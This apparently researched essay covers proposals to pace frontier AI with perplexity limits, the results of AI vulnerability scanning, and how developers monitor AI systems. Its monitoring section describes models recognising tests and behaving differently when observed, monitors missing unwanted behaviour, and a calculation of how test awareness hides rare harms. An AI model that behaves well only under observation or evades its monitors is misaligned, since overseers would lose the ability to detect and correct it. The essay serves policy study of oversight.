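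Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data. He proposed "common limits" that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he said he expected new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test but did not know what they would be.

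Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

His main objection is that pretraining loss reflects only the first of two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and is rewarded for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026). A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more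 capable o3.

Kaplan also thought companies could make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. He feared that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce AI that departs from what people want. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and that flaws in some probably contributed to recent incidents.

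Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, the models' average losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to use the same test passages.

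The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and he acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pretraining. Kaplan wants companies to track loss alongside the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a perplexity limit even though they think companies could manipulate it. They argue that a limit would at least slow progress and that the companies could add other measures later.

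Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses models that anyone can download to estimate how much a limit might slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall. If the most advanced private models behave the same way, the limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov doubts anyone can assume that they do.

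Google Flu Trends had a related weakness, because changes to Google's website altered what people searched for. Perplexity could likewise become less informative about capability once companies started training their models to satisfy a limit. The CDC's counts of sick patients could expose such errors in Google Flu Trends, and direct tests of finished models could expose errors in judging capability from perplexity.

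Outsiders cannot measure a secret model's perplexity. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check that companies obeyed or what would happen if a company disobeyed. Larsen and colleagues want auditors who can read a company's training methods and data. A perplexity limit would therefore depend on on-site inspectors, as knowledge of Iran's centrifuges did.

### Finding flaws in software faster than people fix them

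Software is the easiest of the four to inspect, because a program does not react to the search and a tester can often prove a flaw is real by making the program fail. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found fewer than 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and more than 85 percent in 2026.

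In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a powerful model so they can look for flaws in important software. The company also searches open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, and records what it finds in a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by a security company, gives the November figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had counted the same categories in September:

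| Ledger entry | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In about two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Fewer than 1 percent of its findings have a recorded fix. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the software's maintainers, who had not yet heard about most of the flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that maintainers had been told about another 4,866 flaws that had no recorded fix. They had therefore fixed about 4 percent of the flaws they knew about.

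The ledger also leaves out some successes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may quietly fix flaws in their own products, and these fixes never appear in the ledger. Anthropic has also updated the ledger irregularly, so other fixes may be missing.

Human review and repair have been the bottlenecks. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, must then decide whether each report matters and change the program without breaking it. Anthropic says 94.2 percent of its findings are real. But according to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's new scanning service did not describe security flaws. Part of the gap may be due to reports of real mistakes in the code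 that no attacker could use.

AI can also write the fixes. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 seldom fully repaired six difficult flaws without changing how the program behaved. Developers have since released stronger models, so this result is a poor guide to what AI can do now. Even if a fix is perfect, somebody has to accept it and users have to install it.

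The forecast that AI would make software flaws visible is therefore coming true very quickly, but the forecast of what would follow depends on how fast people act on those flaws. Attackers can look for the same flaws, just as both armies in Ukraine use the same kinds of drone. The government Amodei imagines would also need unfixed flaws of this sort to read its citizens' phones.

### Watching AI systems

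Altman and Brockman want the first limit on AI to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers can see far more of a model than any government can see of a citizen. They can record every word it writes and every command it runs on their computers, and other AI systems can read the records without tiring, so analysis is only a small bottleneck.

Even so, monitors have missed some unwanted behaviour, and models often identify a situation as a possible test. Pachocki expects today's main methods of checking models to become less reliable and models to recognise tests more often. Before companies passed a limit, he would require progress such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

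A model's awareness of testing makes good results less reassuring, though it does not prove bad intent, since the model may behave exactly as it would elsewhere. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, but never when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, 10,000 tests would have a 63 percent chance of revealing the problem. If it suspected 90 percent of the tests, the chance would fall to about 10 percent, and developers would need 100,000 tests to get back to 63 percent.

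People adapt to observation in similar ways. Hamas let Israel see exercises that looked routine, and Chinese citizens give safer answers when a researcher can identify them. But a model can adapt without a plan, because training can favour whatever behaviour scores well under observation, and the model may behave differently elsewhere. Amodei warns that problems may arise in training without appearing in tests, because models behave differently in different circumstances.

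Developers can also study a model in ways that no intelligence agency has been able to study people. They can run the same model thousands of times, changing one detail of its situation each time, and they can examine the calculations inside it. Israeli analysts could do neither with Hamas's leaders. Research on models' internal calculations may eventually provide direct evidence of what a model is trying to do, which would make an AI's intent easier to forecast than a person's. Until then, developers have to infer a model's aims largely from what it does and writes.

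### Where seeing is enough

Each kind of overseer can do some things by seeing alone, while others require knowledge of plans or aims:

| Watched | Visibility is enough to | Knowledge of intent is needed to |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Fine people for visible offences or trace who attended a protest | List people who hide their opposition or predict who will act |
| States | Count large data centres and enforce a limit on known chips | Tell whether a rival plans to use its AI for an attack |
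| Software | Find flaws and check that a repair works | Predict which flaws attackers will use |
| AI systems | Block forbidden actions and record what a model did | Know that a well-behaved model will stay that way when nobody is checking |

Overseers can avoid some of the harder problems by making rules about things they can record. Inspectors can check a limit on chips in a declared building more easily than a promise not to seek superintelligence. A company can deny an AI agent access to a bank account without knowing whether the agent would misuse it. A repressive government can likewise punish everyone who attends a meeting without finding out why they came.
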